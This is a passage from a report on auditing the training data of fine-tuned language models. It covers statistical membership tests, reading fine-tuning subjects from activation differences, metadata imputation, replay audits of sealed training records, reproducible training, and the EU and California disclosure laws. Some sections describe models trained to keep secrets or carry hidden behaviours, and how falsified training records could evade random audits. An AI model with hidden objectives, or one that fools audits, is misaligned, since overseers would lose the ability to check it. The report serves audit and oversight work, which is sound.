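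The framework does not solve the problem for data collected after a model's release. Another of its tests treats books published by 2021 as likely training data and compares them with books from 2023, the design that Meeus and colleagues criticise. Niu and colleagues also suggest using newly published texts as comparison data for existing models, though they list correcting for differences in date as an open question.

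Someone auditing a model on the Hub could calculate the probabilities from its weights, but to fit the combined score they would need to know that some documents were in the training data. Niu and colleagues suggest getting this information from the developer. An auditor might instead fine-tune a copy of the base model on their own documents and fit the score to that copy, but it is unclear how well the result would carry over to the audited model.

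Suitable comparison texts may also be scarce. If a developer is suspected of training on an entire public dataset, none of it is left for calibration. The dataset's owner would still have comparison texts if they had kept back a random tenth before publishing the rest.

A positive result would still leave some doubt about where the text came from. As the lineage graphs described earlier show, datasets often contain text copied from one another, so the developer may have used a later dataset that contains the same documents. The method can also test only data that the auditor already has, so an outsider without access to a set of private emails could not test whether a company fine-tuned a model on them.

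### Reading the subject of the training from internal activity

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, offer a method that needs no candidate dataset. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every token. These numbers are called activations. Minder and colleagues compared the activations of models before and after fine-tuning:

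1. They ran 10,000 samples of ordinary web text through both versions of a model. The text had nothing to do with the fine-tuning.
2. For each of the first five token positions, they took the activations from the middle layer, subtracted the original model's from the fine-tuned model's, and averaged the differences over all the samples.
3. They translated the average difference into words using Patchscope, a technique that inserts the numbers into the model while it processes a simple prompt and records which words it predicts next.
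4. They also added an enlarged copy of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered everyday requests. This exaggerated whatever the fine-tuning had changed.

The words predicted for a model trained on risky financial advice included "stocks", "options" and "investments". When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the altered model gave investment tips.

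The researchers also tested a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers, as in the subliminal learning experiments described in the previous section. For this model, the words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Someone reading its training data would have found only numbers, so for some traits the weights may be more informative than the data. However, the study included only one such model.

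To measure how much these clues help, Minder and colleagues gave them to an AI agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to describe each model's fine-tuning. Of the 33 models tested, 20 had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had been trained on harmful advice, six had learned to keep a word secret in a guessing game, and one was the cat-loving model. Another AI model graded the agent's descriptions from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 usually meant the agent had identified the general subject, and higher grades required details.

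| What the agent could use | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences only | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences and up to five prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Up to 50 prompts, no activation differences | 39% | 1% |

With the activation differences and five prompts, the agent identified the general subject for 30 of the 33 models. An agent that could only question the models did much worse, even with ten times as many prompts. The paper also claims that the activation differences made the agent over 30 times better at finding details, but that figure is less precise than it looks because it depends on the question-only agent's result of 1%. This cannot be a share of 33 models, because one model would be 3%, so it may refer to repeated runs.

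The method also worked with a less suitable comparison model. For five of the false facts, the researchers compared the fine-tuned model with the pretrained model instead of the chat model it was directly made from. The agent did about as well, although the difference between the two models also included everything the chat model had learned since pretraining. This could help when a model's page names the original base model but leaves out an intermediate one.

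### Why ordinary data weakens the trace

Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can reduce its loss by shifting its activations towards baking regardless of the text. Nothing in the training data penalises the shift, so it also appears when the model processes unrelated web pages.

They tested this by removing the shift. While a fine-tuned model processed text, they took the part of its activations that lay along the average difference and replaced it with the original model's values. The model then became worse at predicting its fine-tuning data, as expected. Two of the three models tested also became better at predicting ordinary text. The result for the third, a small Gemma model, was unclear because almost any replacement disrupted the model.

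If this explanation is right, adding ordinary text to the training data should weaken the trace, because a constant shift towards baking would make the model worse at predicting that text. The researchers added between 4,000 and 80,000 web texts to 40,000 training documents about false facts. Even the smallest amount reduced the trace substantially. With equal amounts of both, the agent no longer reliably identified the subject. Some models also learned the false facts less well, so weaker learning may explain part of the reduction.

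This limits the method's usefulness for models on the Hub. Fine-tuning for general conversation, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. Fine-tuning for a field such as medicine falls in between, and Minder and colleagues found weaker but partly detectable traces in more realistic models of that type. An auditor can infer from a clear result that a model was trained heavily on one subject, but cannot identify the dataset. Finding no trace does not show that the training data was harmless.

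Minder and colleagues also warn that models made for research, like the one in the hidden-objective audit, may be unrealistically easy to read.

### Filling in missing metadata

Software can recover some of the other information that uploaders leave off a model's page. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, June 2026) presents SemFin, a program that predicts five missing fields from a model's tags and the names of the settings in its configuration file. The researchers developed it on 317,133 language models from the Hub.

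| Field | Correct predictions | Average accuracy across categories |
|---|---|---|
| Software library | 98.9% | 78.5% |
| Model type, such as BERT or Llama | 97.8% | 95.5% |
| Task | 93.4% | 77.9% |
| How the model was made from its parent | 91.4% | 66.7% |
| Licence | 78.6% | 57.3% |

The right-hand column weights rare and common categories equally, so it shows that the program is less reliable for unusual models. A version adjusted to favour rare categories did better on them but made more mistakes overall.

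Training datasets are not among the five fields. SemFin uses the presence of a dataset tag as a clue to those fields, but it removes the dataset's name, shortening "dataset:wikitext" to "dataset". A configuration file would be a poor place to look for the name because it mostly describes the model's structure, such as the number of layers. Two people who fine-tune the same base model on different data could end up with identical files.

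SemFin could still improve the earlier counts of undisclosed data, which include quantized and merged models because most pages don't show how a model was made. It predicted this for 167,089 unlabelled models, so a researcher could use its results to estimate a disclosure rate for fine-tuned models alone. That estimate would have some error, because SemFin was trained and tested on labels taken from keywords in names, tags and configuration files. The 91.4% figure therefore measures agreement with those keywords rather than with what developers did.

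### Checking a training record by replaying parts of it

Even a very good test of a finished model gives only indirect evidence about its training data. More direct evidence is possible if the developer prepares for an audit before training begins. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, November 2026) describes a system for a client who pays a company to fine-tune a model and wants to check that the company did the work as agreed.

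The system relies on hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file, and any change to the file gives a different fingerprint. In the full design, an audit works like this:

1. Before training, both sides agree on the base model, the dataset and the settings, and publish hashes of them.
2. At each training step, the company records the loss, the size of the change to the weights, and hashes of the data used and of the model's state. Every few steps it also saves a checkpoint, which contains everything needed to resume training from that point.
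3. When training ends, the company seals the records by handing over a hash that covers all of them and the final weights. It can't alter a record later without changing that hash.
4. Only then does a random draw decide which steps the auditor will check.
5. For each of those steps, the auditor loads the last checkpoint before it, repeats the training from there, and compares the results with the sealed records. They must match exactly.

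A company can write false records before sealing them, but it does not know which ones the auditor will check. If k of N steps are wrong and the auditor picks s steps at random, the chance of picking at least one wrong step is:

```
1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)
```

C(N, s) is the number of ways to choose s steps from N. For ten checks in a run of 200 steps, the chances are:

| Wrong steps | Chance of picking at least one |
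|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00% |
| 5 | 22.83% |
| 10 | 40.85% |

The auditor would have to check 74 of the 200 steps to have a 90% chance of picking at least one of five wrong steps. If only one step were wrong, the auditor would have to check 180, which takes not much less computation than repeating the whole run. The chance of detection can be higher, because the auditor also repeats the steps between the preceding checkpoint and the chosen step. With a checkpoint every five steps, ten random checks would have had a 55% chance of covering at least one of the five wrong steps in the researchers' 200-step runs.

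Xia and colleagues tried the system on Qwen2.5-7B, in a run of 100 steps with three planted errors. The random draw selected ten steps. The auditor accepted seven and then rejected step 35, where the recorded size of the weight change was zero but repeating the training gave about 0.085. It also rejected the other two errors, a false loss and a skipped update, when directed to them. A run without errors passed. Training took 363 seconds and the audit took 145 seconds, or 40% as long, even though the audit stopped at the first error.

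### What an audit costs and what it leaves open

The auditor can try to save time by concentrating on steps with unusual records. Xia and colleagues tested this on a smaller model. When the errors were steps with a learning rate four times too high, checking unusual steps more often cut the median audit time by 49% with five errors and by 67% with ten. But the audit took 38% longer than one with purely random checks when the errors were five skipped updates, which did not stand out in the records. These figures are somewhat artificial because the researchers decided how many steps to check using the positions of the errors, which a real auditor would not know.

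The company's training also takes longer, whether or not anyone audits it. For a 7-billion-parameter model, making training exactly repeatable and recording it added 13.4% to 49.9% to the running time, depending on the length of the texts. Almost all of the added time came from the repeatable calculations, which are slower.

Passing an audit shows that the checked parts of the run match the sealed records, but not that the unchecked parts do or that the data was good. The version that Xia and colleagues tested could confirm that the data used at a step matched its record, but it left out the part of the design for confirming that this data came from the agreed dataset.

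The auditor needs the training data, the checkpoints, and the same type of processor and software that the company used. A hospital could let a trusted auditor check a model trained on patients' letters, but it could not let the public do so. This kind of check also doesn't work for models already on the Hub unless their makers kept the necessary records.

### Making every step repeatable on any machine

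Repeating a training run on different hardware normally doesn't reproduce the exact weights, because of rounding. Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the result. If a machine keeps three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00, and adding 0.004 again still gives 1.00. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.01. Different processors add numbers in different orders, and the discrepancies grow over thousands of training steps. An auditor who gets slightly different weights can't tell whether the cause is rounding or a small amount of undisclosed data.

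*Open-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Gensyn removed these differences when it trained a 1.6-billion-parameter base model, released in September. The software adds numbers in the same order on every machine and treats very small numbers the same way. It calculates each random number directly from a starting value and a position in the sequence, so the hardware doesn't affect it. The order of the training data also stays the same, however many processors share the work.

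As a result, one ordinary computer can repeat a step that originally ran on 48 data-centre processors, by doing each processor's work in turn, and get exactly the same bits. Gensyn released the full pretraining dataset, a checkpoint for every 100 steps, a hash for every step, and a tool for checking them. The run stopped and restarted several times, and after each restart the team tested this reproducibility by comparing the hashes of repeated steps with the earlier ones.

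Repeating the whole run on one machine would take far too long, so the plan is for many people to check different steps. If they confirm all 80,957, undisclosed data could not have entered at any step. A model card cannot provide this assurance. The declared data could still contain errors, biases or benchmark questions, but it is public, so anyone can search it.

Donaghy and colleagues estimate that repeatable training was about five times slower than training with standard software, excluding the time spent calculating hashes. The training speeds they report imply a factor of about 6.7 when hashing is included, as it was in the actual run. Open-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of benchmarks, against 31.9 for a similar-sized OLMo model. Most of that gap may be unrelated to repeatability, because the OLMo model had trained on ten times as much text.

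Open-1B is a pretrained model, and Donaghy and colleagues do not test fine-tuning. The same approach should be more practical for fine-tuning, since a fivefold slowdown matters less for a run that takes an hour than for one that takes a month. Someone who fine-tuned Open-1B with the same tools could, in principle, let others check both the pretraining and the fine-tuning data.

The methods differ most in how much they require of the developer:

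| Approach | What it needs | What it can establish | Does it work without the developer's help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing losses with the base model | A candidate text and both models | Weak evidence that the model trained on the text | Yes |
| The statistical framework of Niu and colleagues | A candidate dataset, token probabilities from both models, similar texts that were not in the training data, and some texts of known status | That a collection probably contains training data, and which documents are likely to be training data, with a limit on errors | Partly; the developer may be the only source of texts known to be in the training data |
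| Activation differences | The weights of both models | The general subject of narrow fine-tuning, but not the dataset | Yes |
| Metadata prediction with SemFin | A configuration file and tags | Task, licence, model type, library and how the model was made, but not the datasets | Yes |
| ReplayAudit | Records sealed at the end of training, checkpoints, the training data and matching hardware | That the checked steps match the records | No |
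| Repeatable training, as in Open-1B | Special software from the first step, and all the data, checkpoints and hashes | That the declared data and method produced the weights, if people check every step | No, but anyone can do the checking once the developer has released the materials |

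## What EU and California law ask of those who fine-tune models

Two laws now require some developers to disclose information about their models' training data, which outsiders can only partly discover on their own. The European Union's AI Act requires a public summary of a model's training content, and a California law, AB 2013, requires a summary of the datasets used to develop a generative AI system. The EU summary must be more detailed, but AB 2013 covers far more people, because almost nobody who fine-tunes another company's model has to publish the EU summary.

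### Which models the EU rule covers

The EU duty falls on "providers" of "general-purpose AI models", which are models that can competently perform many different tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets both terms. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission enforces these rules and will apply its own interpretation.

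A model normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language or turn text into images or video, and if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic). Training a one-billion-parameter model on a large amount of data takes roughly that many. Models that meet both conditions but do only one job, such as transcribing speech, don't count as general-purpose. Many fine-tuned models on the Hub don't meet the conditions, including those descended from BERT, which took far less computing power to train.

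The provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. Uploading a model to a public hub counts as putting it on the market, and the uploader is the provider, not the site. The model can be free, but it must be supplied as part of a commercial activity, so a hobbyist may have no duty.

Providers of free and open-source models can skip some technical documentation, unless the model is among the most advanced, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk. They must still publish the summary. The Commission's reason is that an open licence does not necessarily reveal much about the training data, and the counts in the earlier sections support this.

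### The one-third threshold

Someone who modifies another provider's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the new model only if the change to its generality, capabilities or systemic risk is significant. As an indicative test, the European Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. For many language models, developers can estimate both amounts with a simple formula:

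```
training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens
```

Suppose someone takes a 7-billion-parameter model that its maker trained on 15 trillion tokens, and fine-tunes all of it on 1 billion tokens:

| | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 6 × 7 billion × 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²³ |
| Threshold | One third of that | 2.1 × 10²³ |
| Fine-tuning | 6 × 7 billion × 1 billion | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ |

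The fine-tuning run is at one five-thousandth of the threshold. Both runs have the same number of parameters, so only the number of tokens matters, and this person would have to fine-tune on more than 5 trillion tokens to become a provider.

The original developer often has not published enough to work this out. In that case the threshold is a third of 10²³ FLOP for an ordinary model and a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for one with systemic risk. The first figure is lower than the true threshold in the example, but the fine-tuning run still used only about 1/800 of it.

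The Commission intended this result. Its *General FAQ* states that people who fine-tune a model become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and the Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that few modifications currently qualify. It argues that a modification large enough to pass the threshold is likely to have used a lot of data and changed the model significantly. That is reasonable, but smaller modifications can also change a model significantly. In AuditBench, 6,000 conversations were enough to give Llama 3.3 70B a hidden behaviour. The threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could in principle count a small but consequential fine-tuning run as a significant modification.

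The threshold also excludes large companies when they build on someone else's model. DeepSeek made its small distilled models by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on 804,745 examples. Even if the examples averaged 10,000 tokens and DeepSeek trained on them three times, the total would be about 24 billion tokens, or about 1/200 of the threshold for a base model trained on 15 trillion tokens. However, DeepSeek built R1 itself on its own base model. A provider's summary must cover every stage of training, so a summary for R1 would have to include its fine-tuning data.

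### What goes into an EU summary

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out a form with different levels of detail for different kinds of data:

| Kind of data | What the provider must publish |
|---|---|
| Large public datasets | The name and a link, or a general description if there is no link |
| Other public datasets | A general description |
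| Data licensed commercially from rights holders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets from third parties | The names of the main ones if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Data scraped from websites | The crawlers used, the dates, a description, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content |
| Data from users | Whether there is any, and which products it came from |
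| Synthetic data made by or for the provider | The names of the models that generated it, if they are on the market, and information about any others |
| Anything else, such as examples written by hired workers | A description |

Small firms can list fewer domains. Nobody has to give the proportions of the mixture, and the ranges for total size are very wide. One runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens of text. Two other questions cover copyright opt-outs and the removal of illegal content.

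A modifier who does pass the threshold reports only the data used in the modification, names the original model and links to its summary if there is one. In principle, a reader could then follow the links from the fine-tuning data back to the pretraining data.

The form requires names and links only for "large" public datasets, meaning those that make up more than 3% of all the public data of the same type used in training. A modifier who used a single public dataset must name and link it even if it has only 10,000 examples, because it is 100% of the total. A company that reports on a whole model trained on 15 trillion tokens of public text has to name only datasets of more than 450 billion tokens, which would exclude any ordinary fine-tuning dataset. If the company has already released the base model, it can publish a separate summary for the fine-tuned version, covering only the added data.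 The 3% would then presumably apply to that smaller total. The same fine-tuning dataset could therefore get a link or only a vague description, depending on how the company organises its releases.

The provider should post the summary on its own website and with the model everywhere it distributes the model, which would include the model's page on the Hub. The duty began on 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand corrections and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office can check whether a provider has filled in the form correctly, but it does not check whether particular works were in the training data.

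Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Those models include Llama 3.1, which people still fine-tune, so even a conscientious modifier may have no summary of the original model's training data to link to.

### California's AB 2013

AB 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026 and has no computing threshold. The text in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) defines a developer as any person, company or state or local agency that makes or "substantially modifies" an AI system for public use. A substantial modification is a new version or other update that "materially changes" the system's "functionality or performance", expressly including retraining and fine-tuning. The law covers generative systems released since 2022, including free ones. It would not cover a non-generative model, such as one that only sorts film reviews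 into positive and negative.

The law firm Goodwin (2025) warns that AB 2013's fine-tuning clause could cover many companies that only build products on the leading models. Popular AI (2026) adds in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* that the law has no minimum company size and no general exemption for open-weight releases. Someone who publishes a fine-tuned chat model on the Hub could therefore be a developer under the law, though a small adapter might not change the model materially.

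Developers must post a "high-level summary" on their own website, covering twelve topics. Here is how a hobbyist who fine-tuned a chat model on recipes might answer:

| Topic | Invented answer |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the datasets | Two cooking forums |
| How the data serves the system's purpose | It teaches the model to suggest recipes |
| Number of data points | About 3,000 |
| Types of data points | Questions from users, with recipes in reply |
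| Copyright, trademarks and patents | Most of the posts are probably under copyright |
| Whether the developer bought or licensed the data | No |
| Personal information | Some usernames |
| Aggregate consumer information | None |
| Cleaning or other processing, and its purpose | Removed adverts so that the model would not repeat them |
| When the data was collected | March 2026 |
| When the developer first used it | April 2026 |
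| Synthetic data | None |

Writing this would take the hobbyist perhaps half an hour. Readers would learn a good deal about the model from it, but they couldn't recover the 3,000 recipes. The hobbyist would also have to state publicly that they had copied other people's posts without a licence, which is one of the reasons for withholding data suggested in the first section.

The documentation covers "data used by the developer", which most naturally means that people who fine-tune a model have to describe only the data they added, much as in the EU. The definition of training is broader than usual because it includes testing and validating. A developer who follows it literally would list test datasets along with training datasets.

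The California law exempts systems whose sole purpose is security and integrity or operating aircraft, and military or national security systems available only to a federal entity. It also doesn't count a hospital's medical staff as members of the public, so a hospital that fine-tuned a model on patients' letters for its own doctors would apparently not have to provide a summary. It would have to provide one if it offered the model to patients.

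Conventus Law points out that AB 2013 does not define "high-level" and contains no compliance mechanism. According to Popular AI, California would probably have to enforce the act through its general law against unfair competition, and the state's justice department has requested money to monitor and enforce compliance.

### What developers have posted

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have all posted disclosures. OpenAI's disclosure groups the data for all its systems into broad categories, such as public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It gives the year collection began as around 2018. xAI's disclosure uses similar categories, according to Popular AI. An illustrator who wanted to know whether xAI's model Grok was trained on a particular drawing might learn of a source and a period to check, but neither OpenAI nor xAI has to provide a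 searchable list of works.

These pages come from large companies and describe their own products. They show how little detail a developer with a legal department thinks it can publish without being penalized, but they don't show how many small publishers of fine-tuned models have posted anything.

### xAI's challenge in court

xAI sued California on 29 December 2025, three days before the deadline. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argued that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company makes three constitutional claims: that the law compels it to speak, that forcing it to reveal trade secrets amounts to taking its property, and that the wording is too vague to follow. It has since argued that even a partial list of sources could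 tell rivals what data to collect.

In early March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block enforcement while the case continues. He criticized xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). California similarly argues on appeal that xAI has not identified a single trade secret it would have to publish.

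The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit heard arguments on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision by 28 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where California's power to demand information would end. The duty to publish remains in force while the court decides. The constitutional claims will remain unresolved whatever the court decides about temporary relief.

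The free-speech claim depends heavily on which test the judges apply. Bernal treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, which governments can regulate more freely than other speech. xAI wants strict scrutiny, under which California would have to show a compelling interest and a rule closely fitted to it. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that if California loses on that basis, nearly any disclosure law could be endangered, while a ruling on property or vagueness would probably do less damage to other laws.

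### Whether summaries are worth having

Sociologists of data and lawyers for advocacy groups hold quite different views on the value of disclosing training data. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that knowing what is in a dataset reveals little about why it is there. In his account, people build datasets through a series of improvised decisions, then describe the process as if it had been orderly and nobody had had a choice. For example, companies don't explain how their crawlers select web pages, although research suggests that the selection can favour older, well-connected English-language sites. Orr calls the disclosures so far broad and vague at best, and doubts that more detail of the same kind would make developers accountable.

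The EU form supports part of his argument. Its question about removing illegal content explicitly excludes how developers select data to improve a model's capabilities, and that kind of selection mattered a lot in the OpenThoughts experiments.

But Orr is mainly concerned with the enormous datasets behind the leading companies' models. For a model fine-tuned on one small dataset, the reason for choosing it is often obvious, and a reader with the data can do a lot without knowing the reason. Leaderboard users found TruthfulQA questions in UltraFeedback without needing to know why anyone had put them there. The obstacle was that some developers had not named their data, and more detailed summaries would have helped.

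Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), with 28 scholars and civil society groups, defend AB 2013 in a brief to the appeals court. They compare the summary to a list of ingredients and emphasise how little the law requires, since developers don't have to hand over datasets or source code. They say the information could be used by, for example, financial advisers with duties to their clients and companies that might be liable for the AI products they buy. The comparison with food works well for the recipe model above, but less well for a disclosure that covers all of a company's systems and lists "publicly available data", because that term is too broad, much like "plants" on a food label.

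Two lawyers from the group, Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), give a stronger example in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* Researchers found child sexual abuse material in a dataset used to train an early text-to-image model. As Whitmer and Rashkovich acknowledge, the researchers could do this because they could look inside the dataset. A high-level summary would not have been enough to find the images, but if it named the dataset, it could have helped afterwards by showing which other models had been trained on it.

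Another argument for disclosure is safety. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), from the AI policy group CAIDP, suggests that removing certain training data is probably the best safeguard against people using AI to help make chemical or biological weapons, and that without disclosure nobody can tell whether a developer has done it. Developers could report this when they answer AB 2013's question about cleaning. CAIDP also supports California in the case.

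The trade-secret objection has some force for fine-tuned models, because the added data is often a small company's main advantage over its rivals. But both laws let such a company keep much about its data secret. The EU form requires almost no information about licensed data and allows general descriptions of most other private data, while AB 2013 requires companies to disclose the sources of their data but not the data itself.

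The burden on small publishers depends mostly on where the data came from. The recipe hobbyist already knows the answers, but someone who trains on AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled, which names 19 source datasets and draws indirectly on many more, would struggle to say whether it contains personal information or who owns the text. The EU exempts nearly everyone who fine-tunes, which avoids this problem but means it learns nothing from them. California could have reduced the problem by letting people refer to the documentation of any public dataset they used.

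### What each summary would let an outsider do

Earlier sections covered three uses of training data: repeating the training, checking for benchmark overlap and auditing behaviour. Suppose, for comparison, that both laws applied to the models in those sections.

Neither summary would usually be enough to retrain a model. The EU version could lead a reader to all the data for OpenThinker3-7B, whose one dataset is public, but not for the DeepSeek distilled models, whose examples DeepSeek generated but did not release. Neither law requires developers to disclose training settings, and California's AB 2013 doesn't require a link to the data. The only information about training data in Reflection 70B's original model card was that Glaive had generated synthetic data, and that alone covers two of the California law's twelve topics.

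A link to the dataset is the most useful disclosure for finding benchmark overlap. With a link to UltraFeedback, anyone could search it and find the 811 TruthfulQA questions. A description such as "synthetic conversations with ratings" would satisfy the EU rule for smaller public datasets but would not reveal the overlap. Neither law requires developers to trace a dataset's own sources, so a model trained on Caco could have a complete summary that never mentions Omni-MATH. California's broad definition of training also covers testing, so a developer whose summary lists GSM8K may have trained the model on it or only tested the model with it.

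In a brief supporting California, AI researchers made the related point that undisclosed data can conceal benchmark contamination and other problems that "cannot be reliably assessed from model outputs alone", as quoted in MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). The disputes over leaderboard scores support this point. But a summary that gives only broad categories of data would still conceal these problems.

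The EU form is most useful for auditing behaviour, because it requires providers to name the models that generated their synthetic data. An auditor could then test these teacher models for traits they may have passed on. The form would have required Reflection's developer to say whether the training text came from Claude or ChatGPT, as users had asked. It does not require the teacher's system prompt, and a provider that used its own unreleased model has to give only some information about it. On synthetic data, AB 2013 requires developers to disclose only whether they used it.

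Auditors also have trouble with small datasets. The EU rule requires only a general description of a public dataset that makes up 2% of a model's public training data. In one of the harmful fine-tuning datasets that Egler and colleagues used, only 1% of the examples were harmful.

Both laws also rely on companies to describe their training data honestly. A regulator who suspected a false summary could demand information from the company, but outsiders cannot. The summary contains nothing that a reader could check against the training run, such as the hashes Gensyn released for Open-1B.

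### What the Hub asks for

Disclosure on the Hub remains voluntary, though the metadata block has fields for two items that also appear in the EU form, the base model and the training datasets. An accurate entry in the dataset field can be more useful than a California summary because it leads to the data, but it can also be less informative because the field has no room for where private data came from or what the developer removed. The uploader can include those details, and the name of the teacher model, in the card's free text.

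Hugging Face made some documentation a condition of taking part in the Open LLM Leaderboard, but it did not require disclosure of the training data. Neither law obliges the Hub to ask for more, since both put the duty on the person who develops or modifies the model.
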